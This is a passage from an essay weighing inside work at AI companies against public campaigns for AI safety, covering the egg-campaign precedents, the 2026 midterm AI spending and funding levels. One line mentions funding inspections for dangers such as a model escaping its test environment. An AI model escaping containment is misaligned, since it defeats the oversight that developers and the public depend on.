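|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | $50m | $20m | Refuses |
| Campaign adds $40m, but only if the company refuses | $50m | $60m | Agrees |
| Campaign adds $40m whatever the company does | $90m | $60m | Refuses |
| Insiders make the measure $10m cheaper | $40m | $20m | Refuses |
| Campaign adds $25m, but only if the company refuses | $50m | $45m | Refuses |
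| That campaign and the insiders together | $40m | $45m | Agrees |

A campaign that continues whatever the company does won't change the company's decision, because it costs the company $40 million either way and refusing is still $30 million cheaper. This is a problem for groups that will accept only a full pause. A pause might cost the company billions, far more than such a campaign could threaten. The company also has no reason to make a smaller concession if the group would protest just as hard afterward.

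Such a group can be useful without giving up its goal. In the example, it could keep up almost $10 million of pressure after the company agreed, and agreeing would still cost the company less than refusing. The group might stop picketing the company's offices, say publicly that the company had done better than its rivals, and keep asking governments for a treaty. The example matters less to campaigners who want a law, since a legislature can bind a company without its agreement.

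### What happened with eggs

Animal advocates have tried combining outside pressure with inside work for decades. In 1999 the protest group PETA began a campaign against McDonald's, which was already working with the animal scientist Temple Grandin on inspections of its slaughterhouses. The next year McDonald's told its egg suppliers to give each caged hen about 50% more space, and PETA suspended its campaign. Holly Elmore gives a later example. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, welcomed it when the meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a start-up growing meat from cells, while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media.

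The Humane League usually asks a company privately for a pledge, campaigns if it refuses (as in the second row of the table) and stops when it agrees. Companies around the world have made more than 2,000 pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance, the coalition behind many of the campaigns, reported in 2023 that companies had met 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2022. McDonald's finished switching to cage-free eggs in the US about two years early.

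Some of the hardest pledges were due later. Walmart and Kroger, two of the largest American grocers, promised in 2016 to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, and neither did. About 40% of American hens lived outside cages in 2024, up from about 6% in 2015, but some of that rise came from state laws, such as California's ban on selling eggs from caged hens. Companies have also been slower to keep pledges about chickens raised for meat, which would cost them more.

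We can't tell from the figures how much the cooperative groups contributed, because a company that signed after a friendly meeting may have known what the Humane League did to firms that refused. The campaigns do show that a company can end the pressure by making a promise and then not spend the money to keep it, so campaigners have to check that companies follow through and be able to resume the pressure if they don't.

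This would be harder with AI, because anyone can read an egg box, but only people with access to an AI company can tell whether it tested a model properly. Outside campaigners may therefore depend on insiders or evaluators to find out whether they won anything. An AI company also has more to lose, since slowing down could make it lose its place in the market, whereas cage-free eggs are only slightly more expensive.

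### Could campaigners cost insiders their access?

Elmore has heard many insiders worry that if some people concerned about safety are hostile to AI companies, the companies will stop cooperating with all of them. Government officials could react the same way. The danger is greatest where decisions are made by a few people who all know each other, which is how CeSIA's co-founder describes AI policy in the French government.

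He learned this from his own mistakes. In his early meetings he delivered urgent talking points regardless of what the official wanted to discuss, an approach he calls the "bazooka". He thinks this can work with legislators, but in a ministry one bad meeting can end the relationship.

He now tries to be a "useful assistant" instead. He finds out what an official is working on that month and sends a short note about it, even if it has little to do with extinction. He often writes that a measure is politically safe because the same wording is already in another official document. Months later, the official may call with a question about the subject he cares about. CeSIA used its position to help add questions about whistleblower protection and danger thresholds to the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative in which companies describe their safety practices.

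A commenter who works on AI policy in France doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes for which it claimed partial credit, and the co-founder agreed that he didn't really know. The commenter's larger objection was that nobody can correct private advice. A poor memo attracts no public criticism, yet it can make an official stop listening to every group that works on AI safety. A trusted adviser also has a reason not to bring up anything disturbing. The commenter wanted insiders to tell officials openly what they believe and why.

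In a related criticism, Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI says that insiders may count it as a success when an official document repeats their words, but officials mostly repeat what they already found acceptable. The co-founder takes this seriously and warns that an adviser who never says what they really think becomes a sycophant.

These replies change how much losing access would matter. An insider who keeps an official's trust by never asking for anything unwelcome would lose very little if a protester ruined the relationship, while an evaluator who can examine unreleased models would lose a lot.

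So far, campaigning doesn't seem to have led many companies or officials to refuse access. METR began working inside Anthropic in the same autumn that protesters were calling on Anthropic's employees to quit, and ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office while its supporters were sending MPs thousands of emails. Elmore expected pressure to help evaluators, because a company facing public anger would want an independent group to vouch for it. But the Hugging Face attack probably did more than any protest to create that situation. Some loss of access may also go unreported, since officials rarely announce that they have stopped returning someone's calls.

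Shared funding makes the problem worse. Leicht wrote in 2025 that senior officials in the Trump administration were watching who paid for AI safety work and readily dismissed advice they could link to the field's main funders. Officials could therefore ignore a researcher who has never been to a protest because the researcher shares a funder with people who protest.

### Is AI going the way of climate change?

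In 1997, just under half of Republicans and just under half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Politicians who wanted a climate law could then expect little help from the other party.

American voters haven't split over AI in the same way. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll of November 2026 said AI would do society more harm than good. Even if Democrats made up 55% of voters and all of them agreed, about a quarter of the other voters must have agreed too.

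Politicians are dividing faster than voters. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races. According to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, no Democratic advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 have in this election cycle. Trump has opposed binding rules, and several of the industry's richest donors have given mostly to Republicans. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues conclude in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that the backlash against technology companies is Democratic.

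Some Republicans are trying to stop this. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, criticised his own side after the election for allying with large technology companies. Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, supports state AI rules.

Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but they can't pass an AI law on their own because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto any that pass. In 2025, 99 senators rejected the ban on state AI laws because both parties disliked it. Bipartisan votes like that will become much less likely if Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

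Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the movement has to avoid this outcome "at all costs", and he wants its message to appeal to both parties. Elmore once described the opposite danger, in which Trump demands an AI pause and his opponents turn against the idea only because he supports it. She thinks AI will become a partisan issue whether or not anyone campaigns for a pause. The 2026 election supports her view, since the fight over data centres and the industry's donations did far more to divide the parties over AI than a few hundred marchers could have.

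### The industry's election money

Leading the Future, the industry's political network, is made up of super PACs, which are American funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants one light national law that overrides state laws. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million.

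Leading the Future started a month after the Senate vote on state laws, and its first big target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Protesters didn't provoke this campaign, so quiet legislative work can also draw organised opposition once it threatens the industry's interests.

Opponents of Leading the Future soon had money of their own:

| Group | Aim | Main backers | Record in the 2026 elections |
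|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light national law | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | 41 of 48 candidates won, many in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding safety rules | Anthropic and some of its staff | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance | Make AI industry money a liability | AI company employees, teachers' unions | All 5 general-election targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | The same | Democratic donors | All 6 targets lost |

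The two largest groups backed opposite sides in June's Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

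Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but its attacks on him may have backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had supported AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous, and then came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin had an interest in saying this because he was on the losing side. But Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, also thought the plan might have backfired. He suggested in an article carried by Encode AI that Lasher could be worse for the industry than Bores because Lasher supports a moratorium on data centres.

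The race also strengthened pressure inside OpenAI by giving employees something to object to. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million, and NDTV Profit reports that he withdrew it amid massive pushback from staff. Employees of AI companies also fund the Guardrails Alliance, so some people on the inside are funding pressure from outside.

In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage counts. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where two funds linked to the group spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state Trump had carried by 18 points.

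That is weak evidence of a public verdict on AI, because Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House and would have beaten many of these Republicans anyway. Public First backed candidates from both parties who favoured stricter rules, and its Democrats mostly won while its Republicans mostly lost, so party evidently mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. Guardrails Alliance has only one result that the Democratic wave can't explain, the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles.

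It's also unclear how much voters cared. In the NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But The Blaze's opinion column *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders — tech won the midterms* (2026) points out that the subject ranked 19th among issues in a New York Times/Siena survey. Voters did restrict data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of these were in Ohio, and that some only added a zoning rule or an approval step.

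Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will spend again in 2028. Its money may also have more effect in Congress than it had in the election, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. But donations don't guarantee loyalty. The network spent more than $2 million supporting Donalds in Florida before he backed the state rules its funders oppose.

A different problem for Public First's supporters is that much of the group's money comes from an AI company with its own views about which rules are reasonable. Voters in Manhattan could easily have seen the contest as one between two companies, as Lasher described it.

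### Should the movement join forces with other critics?

Campaigners disagree about whether to ally with artists, teachers, parents and opponents of data centres, whose complaints about AI are mostly unrelated to extinction.

Leicht thinks a broad movement would stop focusing on extinction, partly because nobody can see the risk go down. Road safety campaigners could count deaths and use the figures to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits. People who want to prevent extinction have no such number, so they can't easily show a large membership that it's time to ask for something else. He also fears that any scandal would damage everyone, as he thinks happened to AI safety when Sam Bankman-Fried, a crypto billionaire who had funded work in the field, turned out to be a fraud.

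He prefers narrower groups and takes Encode as his model. Encode used its standing as a youth organisation to support legislation against AI-generated sexual images of children. In a later exchange, *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood ;-)*, he clarified that he does not object to the public taking part, but does object to funders "building and incubating" that participation as a strategy.

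Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab draws the opposite lesson from the climate movement. Climate groups have used tactics ranging from street protests to shareholder votes and disagree about a great deal, but they all want to slow and reverse global warming. She thinks critics of AI might find a similar shared goal if they met regularly, though she isn't sure. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects an alliance of AI's critics to attract many people who misunderstand the problem. He cites the argument over how much water data centres use.

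De Simone says PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support the group's proposed solutions. But an illustrator who joins because AI companies copied her work may support a pause today and leave once the companies start paying her.

The London march of February 2026 brought together people who agreed that AI should slow down but differed in their other demands. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group whose co-founders include Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded Extinction Rebellion. Transformer spoke to picture-book authors, people worried about data centres and a musician who wanted to license only worthwhile uses of AI. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all reached the conclusion "slow down". Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over how AI develops, and an assembly might decide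 against a pause.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks the movement has no choice but to find allies who can bring voters, because the industry has more money than people worried about extinction will ever have. He told Transformer that Congress will pass something about AI and that the organised groups that turn up will shape it. He thinks lost jobs and unwanted data centres have the same cause, which is that a few companies have too much power and no guardrails.

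John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, also wants to reach people through their children and their neighbourhoods. His career illustrates one of Leicht's fears. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement but parted with him about two weeks later, after recordings emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' offices. He said he regretted the language. But Sherman's main concern was extinction, so a movement can't avoid this kind of embarrassment just by keeping a narrow focus on that risk.

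Politico's account of the election, as relayed by ynet, supports the broad approach. In that account, safety groups succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday concerns about jobs, children and data centres. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia still spoke of human extinction in his victory speech. But because the election was a Democratic wave, it is as hard to credit the results to the message as to the money.

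A broad coalition also faces the bargaining problem. If nurses, artists and people worried about extinction all want different things, an AI company can't end the protests by meeting one group's demands, so it has less reason to agree to any. It could also satisfy the largest group with a small concession and wait for the rest of the coalition to shrink. The partners could prevent both outcomes by agreeing in advance on a first demand, such as independent testing before release, that they would all reward the company for meeting, even if each group later asks for more.

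The Congress that meets in January 2027 will test the two predictions. If it restricts data centres and protects children from chatbots but does not regulate unreleased models, the coalition will have done what Leicht expected. If a testing requirement passes because members who campaigned on data centres voted for it, the result will favour McCoy's prediction.

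## How can a person or funder choose between the two?

The choice depends mostly on five beliefs, and people who know the subject well disagree about all of them.

| Belief | Answer that favours working inside | Answer that favours public pressure |
|---|---|---|
| How soon dangerous AI arrives | Too soon to build a movement, but with time for useful research | Late enough to organise, or so soon that only a halt would help |
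| Whether safety research can succeed in that time | Probably | Probably not |
| Whether any AI company can be trusted | At least one would act on bad news about its own models | None would stop while its rivals continued |
| Whether a binding international limit is possible | Almost certainly not | Yes, perhaps after a serious incident |
| How likely each strategy is to backfire | Campaigns would divide the parties or cost insiders their access | Company jobs would mostly speed up AI |

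Knowing when dangerous AI will arrive does little to settle the choice without an estimate of how long safety research will take. If dangerous AI is two years away and the research needs ten, taking a job at an AI company can't get it done in time. If dangerous AI is five years away and the research needs three, getting companies to use the results matters more than a halt. If it's twenty years away, both strategies have time to work, and a young person may do best to learn useful skills first.

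People also disagree about how long a campaign takes. Germany's anti-nuclear movement needed almost fifty years to close the last reactors. In an appeal for donations, Maxime Fournes of PauseAI said he was more than 80% confident that his group could build a large and effective movement in under two years if it had ten times the money.

How much a person needs to trust an AI company before working there depends on the job. Protecting models from theft requires very little trust, but 80,000 Hours thinks that working in communications helps only if the company deserves to succeed. It tells applicants to look at what a company spends and which deals it signs, because the staff they meet will tend to believe in its decisions. In 2024 it also pointed them to AI Lab Watch, a watchdog site that rated Anthropic highest on avoiding extreme risks, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That ranking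 is a poor guide now because Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause.

Someone who thinks a treaty is impossible would expect less from public pressure but can still support it, because it might lead to audits or incident reporting. And someone who wants a halt can still work inside an AI company, as Joe Carlsmith does at Anthropic.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how these beliefs combine. Every input below is invented, including the number of people on each side.

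| | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that there is something to win | 30% that this company's choices matter | 10% that a binding limit is possible |
| Chance that the effort decides it | 5% that safety staff decide those choices | 10% that public pressure decides it |
| Cut in extinction risk if it does | 10 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| Effect of the whole group | 0.15 points | 0.3 points |
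| Number of people | 200 | 500 |
| Effect per person | 7.5 in a million | 6 in a million |

The inside column gives 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.10 ÷ 200 = 0.0000075, and the outside column gives 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.30 ÷ 500 = 0.000006. These changes in probability are tiny, but with about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by 6 in a million would save about 48,000 lives on average.

The inside job reduces the risk slightly more, by 7.5 in a million compared with 6 in a million for the outside job. But critics of inside jobs point out that safety staff may also speed up AI. If each employee adds 1.5 in a million to the risk that way, the two jobs are equally good. If each adds 2 in a million, the inside job's net reduction falls to 5.5 in a million and the outside job is better.

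Campaigns can also do harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the campaign raises the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points, for example by turning one political party against AI safety. Divided among 500 people, that is an expected increase of 1 in a million each. The estimated risk reduction per campaigner then falls to 5 in a million, which is again less than the estimate for someone working inside a company.

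These reversals are the main reason not to rely on the result. Nobody knows whether safety staff have a 1%, 5% or 20% chance of deciding what a company does, and changing that input from 1% to 20% raises the inside figure, before deductions, from 1.5 to 30 in a million. The model is more useful for finding out why two people disagree. If they fill it in separately and get different answers, they can look for the row that caused the difference and argue about that.

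### Why dividing by headcount is crude

A person deciding whether to join a group needs to know how much one more person would add, which can differ from the average effect per member. Suppose 20 new safety staff would raise the group's chance of deciding the company's choices from 5% to 5.2%. Each newcomer would then cut the risk by 3 in a million, less than half the average. One more person could also add more than the average, for example if a campaign needs just one more organiser to run a national office.

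People in the same group also differ in how much influence they have. The head of a safety team may influence a release decision that a new engineer never hears about, and one well-connected campaigner may have more influence than fifty marchers. The calculation also leaves out who would take the job otherwise, which affects both the good and the harm a person adds by taking it.

The model treats the two strategies as separate, although each affects the other. Public anger can give insiders an argument their managers will listen to, or it can make an official refuse to talk to them. A binding limit would also reduce the risk much less if nobody used the time to make AI safe, so some of the 30 points in the outside column depend on researchers' work.

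A 30-point cut is possible only if the risk is at least 30%. Someone who puts the risk at 15% could enter at most 15 points, which would halve the outside figure to 3 in a million. The model also leaves out what a person learns in a job, what the work costs, and any effect on dangers other than extinction.

### A campaign group's own estimate

ControlAI has published estimates of this kind for itself. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that $50 million a year would give the group about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence, and that $500 million a year would raise the chance to about 30%. They were appealing to large donors, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the probabilities were "produced mostly by gut feeling".

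The footnote also lists six things that would have to go right:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
- Its cost estimates, such as the price of reaching people through advertising, turn out to be roughly correct.
- The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying if a ban takes longer than a year.
- The issue becomes one of the ten most salient in the United States and two or three other major countries.
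- Governments act on the danger of superintelligence itself and don't get distracted by something else.
- The United States and China join the ban, or the countries that do join are strong enough to deter the rest.

If the six conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a 68% chance for there to be a 10% chance of meeting all six. That seems too high for the fourth, since AI ranked 19th among American voters' concerns in a New York Times/Siena survey. But the conditions aren't independent, and a frightening incident could make several of them more likely.

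In a LessWrong discussion, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader objected that nothing explained why the higher estimate was 30% and not 3% or 0.3%. Another replied that people on the forum often use gut-level probabilities to show how confident they are. That's a fair reason to give a number, but a donor shouldn't treat that number as a measured return.

By ControlAI's own estimates, the first $50 million a year adds 10 percentage points and the next $450 million adds another 20, so the early money does about four and a half times as much per dollar.

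### How many people work on each side?

No count of people working on AI safety fully separates the two strategies. The broadest, from September 2025, estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and advocacy. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, respectively. The 2025 count lists a total of about 110 people at AI companies and about 80 at organisations labelled as advocacy.

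The author wasn't raising money for either strategy, but took the figures from organisations' websites and often guessed what share of staff worked on AI safety. Readers pointed out many missing groups, and one said his research centre had nearly twice as many safety staff as the list showed. The advocacy label also covers CeSIA, though it works mostly through confidential memos.

With 110 people inside and 80 outside, the model above gives about 14 in a million for the inside job and 38 in a million for the outside one, before any deductions. The inside job looked better with the invented headcounts.

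A second count, of people working on AI policy in the United States, found about 203 researchers and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Its author ran an advocacy group that most of the field's large donors had refused to fund, and he used the figures to argue for moving people from research to advocacy. He left out his own ten staff, who would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1. He also kept the list of names private, which makes the count harder to check. His advocates include people who lobby officials in private, so the ratio compares research with persuasion more than it compares work inside AI companies with public pressure.

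### Where does the money go?

Far more money goes to research and training than to public campaigns. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the grant-maker committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The campaign group PauseAI said in mid-2026 that it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $3.5 million to expand everywhere it wanted to.

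Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the widest view of funding. It lists amounts for 13 funders that add up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Manifund warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Manifund is also one of the 13 funders, and it benefits if donors see AI safety as a growing field.

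These totals don't show how much money supports each strategy. The table excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety staff, and most of the money behind campaigns on jobs or data centres, which comes from unions, local groups and political donors. The second-largest entry, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is an estimate. By 1 November the foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, hadn't published a list of its grants for making society more resilient to AI.

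### What neglect does and doesn't imply

If few people fund a kind of work, its best projects may still need money, so the next donation may do more good there. This is a point in favour of campaigning. PauseAI could survive on a third of 0.1% of Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026.

But donors may have neglected a cause because they examined it and thought it would fail or do harm. A cause with a hundredth of the money is still a worse choice if its next dollar is a thousand times less likely to help. A cause that looked neglected in 2024 may also have several well-funded groups working on it by 2027.

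The American count includes a more specific argument, which compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but if there are only two people on the site, both should be building. This is persuasive about policy papers that nobody has time to show to a legislator, but it doesn't apply to much of technical research, which can reduce the risk directly if an AI company uses it.

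Grantmakers may be scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that donors want to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years but very few people can find and check projects for them. It estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post was trying to attract applicants, and without the new hire, colleagues might have given much of that money to the same projects. Grantmaking is still worth considering for a person choosing between working at an AI company and working on a campaign.

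### Which work suits whom?

For most people, personal fit probably matters more than a small difference between the two strategies in the model. Someone who is five times as good at research as at organising should need strong evidence in favour of campaigning before giving up research.

80,000 Hours thinks a company job suits people who understand the risks very well, question the effect of their own work and can follow strict security rules. They should also be less sensitive than average to money and social pressure. This is hard for people to judge in themselves, but a useful test is whether they have ever given up pay or friends over a disagreement. Applicants also need to know which job they want, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering people who applied for safety roles toward other work.

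Campaigning draws on different abilities. According to the source of the American count, the best advocates like meeting strangers and can quickly tell what they're feeling, while researchers have usually chosen to spend long hours alone. The same source casts doubt on whether researchers can do the job in their spare time. Ten researchers who each give it a tenth of their week get little practice, so together they may achieve less than one full-time advocate.

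The work doesn't always require experience, though. Miotti and colleagues report that ControlAI's only employee in Canada, who had never worked in policy before, briefed 89 legislators in about half a year. Many of PauseAI's first local organisers were new to campaigning.

Public pressure is easier to try first. A person can volunteer for a month, ask their MP for a meeting and find out whether they're any good at it without leaving their job. Trying a job at an AI company usually means months of applications and then a contract. People can test an interest in safety research without joining an AI company by taking a research fellowship or a job at an evaluator such as METR.

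### Can people change sides later?

Experience at an AI company can make a later warning more credible, but a person who plans to speak out in ten years may miss the best time to do it. 80,000 Hours thinks public messages about AI may be unusually effective now, while opinion hasn't yet hardened along party lines.

Shares and confidentiality duties can also make it hard to leave and speak out. 80,000 Hours adds that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire people who still own shares in an AI company. Anyone who expects to leave should find out before signing what they could say afterwards and how soon they could sell their shares.

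Nobody seems to have counted how many campaigners later get jobs at AI companies. A company might reject someone who had picketed its offices, or it might value a critic who understands the technology. Quiet work, such as briefing legislators, probably hurts a person's chances of being hired less than an arrest does. Someone who is unsure and has strong technical skills therefore has some reason to start at an AI company or an evaluator, provided they set a date to reconsider. Someone whose main talent is organising has little reason to put off campaigning.

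### What a funder can do that a person can't

Most people can do only one full-time job, but a funder can pay for both strategies. Funding both makes sense if the best projects on each side are better than the tenth-best project on either. It also means that a funder who isn't sure whether safety research will succeed doesn't have to put all its money into one strategy. An employee can support both on a smaller scale by working at an AI company and donating part of a high salary to a campaign.

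However, funding both strategies links them. Anton Leicht warned that officials may dismiss a researcher who shares a funder with protesters. Having several independent donors would reduce this problem. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says the grant-maker can typically point other donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant its main funding partner, Good Ventures, would make. One reason is that Good Ventures isn't well placed to support some groups. Coefficient Giving made this claim while recruiting donors, and it chose the projects in the comparison.

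Funders can protect their independence in ways that most employees can't. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it usually donates any shares it gets to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it won't profit from the policies it funds. The Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

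Funders can also make it easier for people to leave AI companies. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Grants like these could help an employee who wants to quit but can't afford to.

Funders can also change what companies find worthwhile. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between AI companies. The inspections would look for security dangers before release, such as a model escaping its test environment. The prize is small compared with these companies' revenues, but it might pay for the first inspection and give staff something concrete to propose.

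A funder can also try to limit the harm its grants do. The same fund says it won't recommend grants for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". In 2026 it asked a panel of outside organisations for advice on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. Such a panel might flag a reckless campaign, but it could also oppose a useful one because established groups dislike it.

### When should someone leave?

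People find it hard to recognise a bad job while their income or friendships depend on it. Before they start, they can list what would make them leave and give the list to someone outside the organisation who will ask about it every six months.

For someone at an AI company, the list might include these signs:

- Managers have changed the job, and most of the work now makes models more capable or helps sell them.
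- After a year, the employee can't name a decision that their team changed.
- The company has broken the promise that persuaded them to join, and its explanation would justify breaking any other promise too.
- Colleagues who take concerns to the board or to outside evaluators get punished for it.
- The employee keeps finding reasons to excuse things that were on the original list.

Losing one argument isn't enough reason to leave a company, because insiders will lose many. Someone who does leave could do the same research at a government institute or an independent evaluator instead of becoming a protester.

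A campaigner should look for different signs:

- The group tolerates talk of violence, or pushes members into breaking the law when they didn't agree to.
- Its numbers rise, but nothing follows. A hundred signatures should eventually lead to questions in Parliament, amendments or meetings with ministers.
- Most newcomers attend one event and never return.
- Its demands have shifted so far toward other complaints that winning all of them wouldn't affect how companies train their next models.
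- It repeats claims after well-informed critics have shown they're wrong.
- One party's politicians have stopped listening, and the group doesn't try to win them back.

ControlAI checks whether its briefings have an effect by counting the public statements legislators make afterwards. Miotti and colleagues recorded 21 declarations about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence by British legislators the group had briefed. That number could rise even if the government kept refusing a ban. Advisers who work in private can ask themselves which officials they met this month and what any of them will now do differently.

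Events outside the organisation can also change which choice is better. If researchers found a reliable way to check what goals a model has acquired, a long halt would be less necessary, and some campaigners would do more good by getting companies to use the method. If the United States and China began negotiating a limit on training, safety staff who know how companies train models might be more useful helping to design inspections to verify compliance.
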